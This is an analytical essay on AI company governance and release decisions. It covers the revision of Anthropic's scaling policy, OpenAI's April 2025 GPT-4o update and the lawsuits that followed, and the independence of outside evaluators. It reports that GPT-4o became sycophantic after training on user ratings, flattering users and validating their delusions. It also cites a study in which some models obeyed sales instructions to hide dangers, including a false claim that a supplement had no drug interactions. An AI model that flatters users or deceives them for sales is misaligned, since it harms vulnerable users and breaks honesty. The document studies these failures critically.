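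The trustees' role in the Responsible Scaling Policy is limited too. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally decide whether a risk is acceptable. They need approval from both the board and the trust only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. This is a useful check on the argument most open to abuse. But the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy, so the trustees cannot veto a revision that removes their power to approve these decisions.

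At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. Under terms the company agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. A committee of the foundation can also stop a release. On paper, these terms are stronger than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation. But nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business when the agreement took effect, so the people checking a decision could be the same people who made it.

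Formal power may also be hard to use. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Almost all employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. The episode showed that a board with full legal authority could lose to employees able to take the company's value with them, although the dispute was not clearly about safety.

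Even a structure that fully protected a company from its investors would not protect it from its rivals. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause while the trust was in place and before it sold any shares to the public. The trustees may have agreed with the change or lacked the power to prevent it.

### Lessons from the chemical industry

The American chemical industry has longer experience with voluntary rules. In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, and the industry lost much of the public's trust. The Chemical Manufacturers Association started the Responsible Care programme in 1989, and its members promised to follow common codes on pollution and safety. At first the association had no explicit penalties for members that did not follow the codes.

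King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions that plants had to report by law from 1987 to 1996, weighted by how poisonous each chemical was. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more were more likely to join. After the programme began, its members improved more slowly than companies outside it.

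The study doesn't prove that Responsible Care made its members worse, since companies that joined may have differed from the others in ways the data didn't capture. But it doesn't support the idea that shared promises improve conduct without penalties. A company could join for its reputation, change little, and benefit from the efforts of more careful members.

AI companies are less able to hide behind one another, because each publishes a framework under its own name and journalists compare the versions closely. But their promises are harder to check. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies' promises with their emissions because the law required the companies to report those emissions. No comparable public record shows how deeply AI companies test their models, so a broken promise could easily go unnoticed.

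### Learning or retreat

Some of the early promises deserved revision. Anthropic wrote its first policy when language models were little more than chatbots, and it left its higher safety levels largely undefined because it didn't know what they would require. A company that could never change its rules would spend money on precautions that no longer helped and might miss new dangers.

The argument against stopping alone also has merit, because customers may move to a less careful company. Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy, but came to think that being honest about this problem was better than keeping a promise Anthropic would not have carried out. They still see a drawback, because a real pause would have been a credible warning and could have pushed other companies and governments to act. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new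 reports. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge based on a prediction about its rivals.

A revision looks more like learning if the company has new evidence that would also convince someone with no stake in its profits, and if the new rule protects the public at least as well. Loosening a rule just as following it would start to hurt the business looks more like retreat. In 2024, for example, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and then extended the interval to six months. It said the shorter deadline had led to rushed, less thorough tests. That is a plausible lesson from experience, although the change also made the policy easier to follow.

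In May 2025, the same month it first applied its ASL-3 security standard to a model, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, rather than from the few employees who might be able to steal a model. This argument was based on risk rather than cost and may well be right, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when Anthropic had less to gain from an easier standard.

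The threshold for automated AI research is the hardest case. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and subjective. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one. This decision has some support, because a threshold that nobody can measure needs replacing. Anthropic had also already published a report on the risk of Opus 4.6 sabotaging its work, although it believed the old rule did not yet require one. But it removed the requirement just as its models were approaching the threshold, and the new policy only recommends a similar requirement to the industry.

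Anthropic still promises that if all of its close rivals can show they have contained the risk of catastrophe, it will match their precautions and delay its most capable models until it has done so. It could not then cite careless competitors as a reason to release such a model early or to withdraw the promise.

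## When usage and revenue figures outweigh a safety finding

Sometimes a company tests a model, someone inside warns that it has a fault, and the company releases it anyway. The important question is how the people who decide weigh the warning against evidence that customers like the model. This problem differs from testing too little, because they already have a warning, and from publishing a misleading report, because they may hide nothing.

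AI companies get much of that evidence from A/B tests. A company gives a new version of a model to a small group of users, leaves a similar group on the old version, and compares, for example, how often each group presses the thumbs-up button and how many users in each come back the next day.

### Why growth is easier to measure than harm

Suppose each group has 100,000 users, and 50% of those with the old version return the next day, compared with 51% of those with the new one. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.2 percentage points, so the gain is clear within a day.

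Suppose the new version also harms some users' mental health. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). If the new version raised that share by a tenth, to 0.077%, about 77 people in the test group would show such signs instead of 70. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 12, so the company couldn't tell whether the new version had caused the increase. It would need about 2.4 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. But if it gave the new version to 500 million people, about 35,000 more of them would show these signs.

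Even a very large test can't detect a harm that nobody measures. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. These harms can also develop too slowly for a short live test to detect.

A company that judges a chatbot by its usage can mistake harm for success, because daily users who find it useful and daily users who have become dependent on it look the same in the figures. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 others for a month, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on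 average. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* cautions that this is only a correlation, and lonely people may use chatbots more, but a company still can't assume that more use means happier users.

If managers release an update whenever the live test shows a gain and the model passes every formal safety test, neither a tester's unquantified unease nor a fault that nobody has written a test for can stop the release. This rule favours release whenever growth is easier to measure than harm.

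### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, shows how this can happen. The update made the model much more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them to please them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

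The problem began in training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them using several reward signals, which might include correctness and safety, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations.

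Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also thinks users' ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published three days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI then reviewed the update in several ways.

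| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| Live comparison test | Ratings, preferences and usage patterns of a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
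| Conversations with expert testers | How the model felt to talk to | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Nothing, because OpenAI had no such test in its release process | None |

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, although its guidelines already told its models to avoid it, its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, and its rival Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. That was too little testing, but OpenAI also had a warning from its testers about the update, which had done well on everything else. It released the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest miss was putting the results of automated and live tests above the testers' warning.

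OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised almost anything they proposed. When one mockingly suggested opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

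The live test was poor evidence against the testers' concern because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the testers were worried about a fault that users might like. The training had the same weakness. If OpenAI trains a model to earn more thumbs-up ratings, the model will probably earn more of them in a live test too, whether it has become more helpful or only more flattering.

### Daily return as a reason to release

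In explaining the decision, OpenAI emphasised that users liked the update. The update also did better on a commercial measure, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. Four employees told them that people who tried the version, which staff called HH, were more likely to come back daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and the return rate had by then become an important measure for his team.

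The accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the release. Both accounts could be true if that discussion happened outside the formal review. If the employees are right, OpenAI's managers had heard about a specific fault that the company had told its models to avoid, which is harder to dismiss than a feeling that something was slightly off.

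The reporting suggests that a metric the company valued for commercial reasons helped to outweigh the warning, but it doesn't show that anyone expected users to be hurt and chose growth anyway. It also relies heavily on unnamed employees, and people may have returned to HH partly because it was better at their work.

OpenAI's next decision may be a clearer example. It replaced HH with GG, a version from late March, although Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding, which were valuable to users as well as to the company, and it was already working on fixes for the flattery. But this time the company knew about the fault before it made the model the default again for hundreds of millions of people.

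### New launch rules and pressure to grow

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception, hallucination (making things up) and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block a launch based on testers' impressions even when live tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. These promises directly address what went wrong in April, but OpenAI still decides when an impression is strong enough to block a launch.

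In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better at recognising mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns in long conversations. Some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. The change counts against the idea that OpenAI always chooses engagement over safety.

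In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, according to four people with access to the message. He said the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that included a goal to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

That same month, Altman said OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company let users choose a friendlier personality. It also announced that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI said it would ask a new council of outside experts how these might affect users' well-being, but it announced the feature before it had their answer. The memo shows that managers saw a safer model as a commercial problem, though nobody has reported that they overruled a specific safety finding to reach the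 growth target.

### An earlier dispute about companion chatbots

OpenAI had argued about emotional dependence long before the GPT-4o update. In 2020 Replika, an app that lets people create an artificial companion, ran on one of OpenAI's language models. Many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, some users wrote online that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts.

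Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She and some colleagues thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report which company ended the relationship, so how much Krueger's warning contributed is uncertain.

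OpenAI had less to lose from caution then, because it had no mass-market chatbot. By October 2025 it had 800 million weekly users and was preparing to lift the ban for adults. Better safeguards or a changed view of users' freedom could also explain the reversal. But the company could no longer claim that emotional dependence was an unfamiliar risk. Krueger said that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

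### What the lawsuits add

Several people and American states have since sued OpenAI. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a man with bipolar disorder alleges that GPT-4o encouraged his religious delusions before he attempted suicide. His lawyers claim that OpenAI designed the model to "maximize engagement", and that the model ended its answers with questions meant to keep him talking.

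Lines also alleges that Altman personally overruled OpenAI's safety team to move up GPT-4o's May 2024 launch, after only a week of testing. His complaint quotes an unnamed employee who said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe. If a court confirms that Altman overruled the team, the launch would be a more direct case of overruling a warning than the April 2025 update. But Lines attempted suicide in March 2025, a month before that update, so his case can't show how the update affected users.

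Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) attributes harms such as suicide and children's addiction to the company's wish to win the AI race. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that the state relies on an analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is weak evidence by itself, because the right answer to many questions is yes. OpenAI could also have trained the model to win users' approval without intending it to flatter them.

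Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. They treat sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as signs that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement and make users dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also say that OpenAI misled people about its safety testing while it undermined safety for profit (Fortune, 2026, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Oregon filed a $2 billion suit on 17 November (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns*).

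The number of lawsuits is weak evidence of whether the claims are true. The eight states share the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in their complaints. The cases could produce much better evidence if courts make OpenAI hand over internal messages that show who received a warning and what they did about it.

### Advertising and instructions to sell

A subscriber who uses a chatbot for three hours a day pays the same as one who uses it for ten minutes, and costs more to serve. Once the company sells advertising, longer use can bring in more money, including from the large majority of users who pay nothing. That could make a manager more reluctant to fix a fault that keeps people talking, though it can't explain the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI introduced advertising only in 2026. Attorneys general from 42 states have demanded records on OpenAI's advertising,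 its methods for keeping users engaged and its handling of sycophancy, according to Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. They evidently suspect a problem but may find nothing wrong.

Commercial aims can also affect a model's behaviour after its release, when another firm instructs it to sell. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested eight models as simulated sales assistants in 32 situations, such as selling food supplements or holidays, in which the more profitable products were more dangerous. The instructions ranged from neutral ones to an order to treat revenue as the only measure of success and omit any warning that might make a customer hesitate.

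With neutral instructions, the models averaged 1.08 on a scale from 1 (protects the user) to 10 (fully harmful). Under the strongest sales instructions, Grok 4.1 failed severely in 41% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 32%, GPT-5.2 in 2% and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. Grok falsely told a user who took blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions. Five of the eight models became more likely to cooperate as the possible harm grew.

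Telling a model to leave out warnings tests its obedience as well as its response to commercial pressure, and Mistral Large failed badly in one case even with neutral instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 also acted as the judge, although its scores agreed fairly well with human raters' scores. Still, the large differences between models suggest that an AI company can train a model to refuse harmful sales instructions. A company whose customers want an obedient sales assistant has a commercial reason to leave the model more compliant, but the experiment doesn't show that any company did so.

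### When overruling testers is reasonable

A company can't hold back every update that makes one tester uneasy, because some testers dislike any change and users lose useful improvements while the company investigates. OpenAI also had a reasonable argument for relying on user feedback in April 2025, since its testers' complaint seemed to be about tone, and asking users is normally a good way to find out which tone they prefer.

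The company can also wait briefly and test the finding further. Suppose a week's delay costs $14 million, and a week of extra tests would prevent $100 million of harm if the testers are right. If there is a 40% chance that they are right, waiting prevents $40 million of expected harm, well above the cost of the delay. The public should want the company to wait whenever that chance is above 14%.

A company that bears only a fifth of the harm would save $20 million by catching the fault, so it should wait only if the chance of a fault is above 70%. If the fault would also cost the company $50 million in lost business, the threshold falls to 20%. Obvious flattery might cost that much business, but people might never trace a slow increase in emotional dependence to an update. A company is therefore most likely to overrule its testers wrongly when a suspected fault would be hard for outsiders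 to see.

The chance that a warning is right depends partly on the testers' record. If they object to nearly every update and are right one time in 20, overruling them is reasonable in this example, even from the public's point of view. To learn their record, the company would have to write down each objection before the release and check later whether the fault appeared. It would also have to test the updates it held back to find out which of those warnings were false alarms.

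A company also has more reason to risk releasing an update if it can withdraw it quickly. Little is lost if a model's jokes are bad for three days. But the company has to notice a fault before it can withdraw the update, and withdrawing it doesn't undo the effect of the model's replies on someone in a crisis.

The best reason to overrule testers is evidence about the specific problem they fear. If they fear that shorter answers will confuse people, but a live test shows that users make fewer mistakes with the shorter ones, the company has good reason to overrule them. In April 2025 OpenAI relied on users' approval, which flattery can increase, when it updated GPT-4o. It could instead have given the old and new versions the same conversations with users who were plainly wrong, and counted how often each version agreed.

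## Evaluators who depend on the company they test

A company can overrule its own testers, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update, and outsiders may never hear of it. A third-party evaluator should be harder to ignore because it has no product to launch, but it usually needs the company's permission to test an unreleased model, and sometimes its money.

An evaluator is independent if it can report an unwelcome finding without losing anything it needs. Five questions help to establish this:

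1. Who chooses the evaluator?
2. Who pays for the work?
3. Who sets the evaluator's access and time?
4. Who decides what the evaluator may publish?
5. Who decides whether it gets the next contract, or the next model?

A company that chooses its evaluator can pick one whose methods usually give reassuring results. If the company also pays the evaluator, the evaluator may fear that the payments will stop. A company can make a test too shallow to find much by limiting access or time, even if the evaluator reports everything it finds. If the company controls publication, it can delay or cut the report. The prospect of future work or access can still influence an evaluator after the company has paid in full. Brundage and colleagues argue that payment should never depend on the result, but that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on a favourable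 finding.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish control over a test's design from control over the resources it needs, such as computing power, money and access to the model. An evaluator may write every question and still rely on a company that can switch off its access. They examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that those that controlled the design but not the resources had at most partial independence. This partly follows from their definition of independence, which includes being able to keep testing without a provider's approval. The result doesn't show that any of the projects softened a finding.

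### Dependence without payment

The British government funds UK AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. The institute doesn't need fees from AI companies, but it can test an unreleased model only if the company lets it. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies grant this access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

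An evaluator that lost early access could still test a model after its release, as any customer can. But it would usually lack access to the version without safeguards and to the model's unedited reasoning, and its findings would come too late to affect the release decision. A government or donor might then doubt that the tests were worth paying for. Losing access can therefore reduce an evaluator's funding even if it has never taken money from an AI company.

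Free computing creates a similar dependence. Some AI companies give safety researchers credits to run their models, which can save a small non-profit a lot of money. Adan and colleagues treat these credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the company can withdraw them, whereas the evaluator controls a charitable grant for as long as it lasts. The credits may make a thorough test possible, but an evaluator that has built its work around them has more to lose by annoying the company.

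### Who tests AI models now

The table applies the five questions to internal red teams and four outside evaluators.

| Tester | Who chooses it? | Who pays? | Who sets access and time? | Who may publish? | Who decides on the next test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red team | The company | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| METR, a non-profit | The company, by offering access | Donors, AI companies or both | Mainly the company | METR, within agreed terms | The company |
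| Apollo Research, which tests for deception | The company, by offering access | Donors, AI companies or both | Mainly the company | Apollo, within agreed terms | The company |
| Irregular, a commercial security firm | The company, by offering access | Its clients | Mainly the company | Irregular, within agreed terms | The company |
| UK AISI | The company, by offering access | The British government | Mainly the company | The institute, which publishes part of its work | The company for access, the government for money |

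The entries on payment for METR and Apollo are approximate. Brundage and colleagues write that AI assessment organisations are generally funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. This doesn't show whether a particular evaluator was paid for a particular test, and the contracts are usually confidential.

These contracts often limit what an evaluator may disclose, although practice varies. OpenAI has published excerpts from its pre-release testing agreements. METR and Irregular have sometimes published details of their tests that were not in the company's own report. METR has also read the unredacted version of a company's safety document and told the public whether the redactions were reasonable. UK AISI publishes more about its methods and findings than most government testers do.

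In every row of the table, the company controls selection, access and the next test, whoever pays. The European Union's Code of Practice loosens this control a little by requiring signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their models if they can find qualified ones. A signatory can't simply stop using outsiders, but it can still replace one evaluator with another.

A company can also disrupt a test without meaning to. Brundage and colleagues report that companies sometimes invalidate earlier results by updating a model during testing, or substitute a weaker version without notice when their computers are overloaded. An evaluator who has only a few days is unlikely to have time to start again.

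Internal red teams can have much better access, since they work beside the people who built the model. But they depend on the company for their salaries and promotions, and often for the value of their shares. Brundage and colleagues compare such self-testing with Boeing's role in certifying the 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The American aviation regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the parts itself, and some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator. In internal surveys, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. An AI company's red team has no such formal duty to a regulator.

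### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on how dependence affects an examiner comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to have a yearly audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

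The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollution in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and sent the readings to the regulator. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence if it filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 to carry out, so auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

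The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left 240 in the old one during 2009 and 2010. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not replace that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a modest profit.
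- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000 and the rest 40,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at factories in the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty in both systems. The percentages in this table are derived from their estimates.

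| System | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | Readings within the legal limit, according to repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old | About 85% | About 56% |
| New | About 67% | About 62% |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this to around 5%.

The false readings clustered just below the limit, a pattern that honest mistakes would not produce. In the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings for dust from factory boilers were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Only 19% of the repeat checks were in that range, and 59% were over the limit. The auditors seem to have invented readings that were low enough to pass without attracting attention by being too low.

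Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at factories in the new one, so the improvement can't be explained just by more honest firms joining the new system. Around 30% of factories submitted no audit in a given year, but the share was similar in both systems, and correcting for the missing reports left the main findings about honesty largely unchanged.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation is a typical difference between a reading and the average). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be chance. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest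 factories, which the regulator punished most severely. This makes the estimate sensitive to a few extreme readings, and capping the highest 1% reduces it to about 0.11 standard deviations. But the researchers had good reason to think those readings were real, because those factories had long records of breaking the rules.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of each one or show that changing who paid the auditors would have been enough. If nobody had repeated the readings, a factory could still have bribed an auditor paid by the central fund. If factories had kept choosing their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have helped auditors win work, despite the checks.

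The evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped is weaker. Reported pollution jumped in the new system at the start of the second year, when the incentive began, but not in the old one. However, the researchers didn't assign the incentive to auditors at random, so something else that changed at that time could have contributed.

### How clients shop for a lenient examiner

A company that can choose among evaluators can get a biased result even if all of them are honest. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and three evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one misses it. A company that hires all three and publishes only the most reassuring report therefore has a 49% chance of making the model appear safe. Over time the company also learns which evaluator tends to give the most favorable results, and can hire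 only that one. Evaluators who notice this have a reason to become more lenient.

Economists have studied this problem among credit rating agencies, which estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors used to pay for ratings, but since the early 1970s the borrowers have mostly paid. The change came as cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying for them. Safety reports are hard to sell to customers for the same reason. Customers have little reason to pay for a report once it is public, while the company that made the model always has a reason to pay for one.

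*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines how American corporate ratings changed when a third agency, Fitch, began to compete seriously with Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In a typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. In industries where its share grew more, the other two agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. By one of the study's calculations, companies with poor ratings were 7.7 times as likely as those with good ratings to default within three years where Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was large.

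Becker and Milbourn think competition probably reduced the profits the agencies could expect from a good reputation, so the agencies put less effort into protecting it. They reject the explanation that borrowers were playing the agencies off against each other, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate almost every public American corporate bond whether or not the borrower pays, so a borrower can't avoid a bad rating by going elsewhere. Sellers of complex securities, such as those built from thousands of mortgages, can shop for a good rating more easily because they can prevent an agency from rating the securities by withholding information.

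Shopping for a favorable evaluator is a greater danger before a model's release than after it. Before release, an AI company is in much the same position as the seller of a complex security, because no outsider can evaluate the model without the company's help, and the company can choose not to invite an evaluator whose methods it dislikes. After release, the company is closer to the issuer of an ordinary bond, because anyone can test the model and publish a bad result.

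Duflo and colleagues cite a more direct comparison, by the economists Strobl and Xia, of two agencies that rated the same corporate borrowers. The borrowers paid one agency and investors paid the other. Their ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This supports the concern about payment, although the agencies may also have differed in other ways.

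More competition doesn't always produce higher ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers ratings of government debt from 2000 to 2016. Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators also appeared to weaken the tendency to inflate ratings to win business. So having more AI evaluators would not necessarily make their results more lenient or more honest. The effect would also depend on who chose among them and whether anybody checked their work.

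An AI company that wanted a reassuring test result could choose between evaluators whose findings differ. When UK AISI, a government tester, and Irregular, a commercial one, tested GPT-6.2 Astra's skill at cyberattacks, Irregular's result was more reassuring. A single comparison can't show whether that was because Irregular was more lenient or because the methods differed. OpenAI also gave both testers access, which it would have had less reason to do if it had been looking for the more favorable evaluator. But it would now know which of the two had given the more reassuring result if it ever wanted one.

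### Why AI evaluators might resist the pressure

AI evaluators differ from the auditors in Gujarat in several ways that could make them more honest, one being that they have more to lose from a bad reputation. Brundage and colleagues write that an auditor's reputation depends almost entirely on the quality and integrity of its work. Evidence from credit ratings also lends some support. Becker and Milbourn cite research which found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and Standard & Poor's between 1997 and 2002.

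How well reputation keeps an evaluator honest depends on the chance that dishonesty will be exposed. Suppose an evaluator expects to earn $1 million from future work with a company, and a harsh report would raise its chance of losing that work by 20 percentage points. The harsh report would then cost it $200,000 on average. If being exposed as dishonest would cost it $5 million, softening the report makes financial sense only when the chance of exposure is below 4%.

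An evaluator who hides a fault is likely to be caught if the fault soon becomes obvious to every user, but the chance could be very low if the model helps a criminal who never reveals which model he used. Even when a fault emerges, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the evaluator hid it or missed it. Errors in credit ratings can also be slow to emerge, since many bonds take ten or twenty years to mature. In Gujarat, the repeat checks made exposure much more likely.

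Many evaluators are non-profits, so nobody gets richer if they win another contract. Brundage and colleagues put METR and Apollo in this group. But a non-profit still has to pay salaries, and it wants influence, which requires access to the newest models. Its staff may sincerely believe that a mild public report followed by private advice will do more good than a harsh report that ends the relationship. They could be right in a particular case, but the public would still get a milder report than the evidence justified.

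AI evaluators also have no agreed pass mark, whereas the auditors in Gujarat knew which number would satisfy the regulator, and many reported a figure just below it. Brundage and colleagues note that the criteria for whether an AI model passes an evaluation are often implicit, and that no detailed set of audit criteria is generally accepted. Without a clear threshold, falsifying results is less useful, but evaluators have more room to make judgements that favour the company. METR published all of its widely differing estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A more obliging evaluator could have published only the estimate that suited the company, without inventing any data.

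Companies' own thresholds can also serve as pass marks. For example, a judgement that a model falls just short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold could be worth a lot of money. But it isn't always obvious which result a company would prefer. Factory owners in Gujarat had no reason to want a high pollution reading, whereas high scores on programming tests attract customers even when the same ability makes a model more dangerous.

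### Why they might not

Only a few companies make the most capable models, so an evaluator can depend on each one for a large share of its income. Auditing rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's yearly fees. An evaluator that worked only for AI companies would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. Brundage and colleagues doubt that evaluators of leading AI models could easily stay within these limits, and suggest that the threshold may have to be higher. An evaluator could also find clients in other industries, but it would then have less time to test the most powerful models.

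A single contract can be large for such small organisations. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that the most basic AI audit would cost between $300,000 and $600,000, and they put Apollo's staff at about 15 to 20 people. Selling other services to the same company can make an evaluator more dependent on it. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. An AI evaluator that also sold advice on safeguards might have to criticise its own work.

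Repeat access probably matters even more than fees because it also affects evaluators that charge nothing. An evaluator that can't get access to a new model has less to offer its donors and staff. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators may face implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could endanger their access to future models. Evaluators can recognize this risk without being threatened, and may not notice that they have become more cautious.

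An evaluator who owns shares in an AI company they test has a conflict of interest even if the company has no say over their future. A former employee with $5 million in shares would lose $250,000 if a damaging report lowered the price by 5%. Brundage and colleagues report that many experts on leading AI systems own shares in the companies that build them. They recommend that the person leading an audit own no shares in the company being audited, and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. They don't want to exclude all shareholders, because too few qualified people might be left. They estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of these models.

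Former employees of a private company can also struggle to sell their shares at short notice. Anthropic's stock market listing should make this easier, but evaluators can also own its shares indirectly through investment funds. A small holding in a broad fund is a much weaker conflict of interest than several million dollars of one company's shares, because a single report would hardly change the fund's value.

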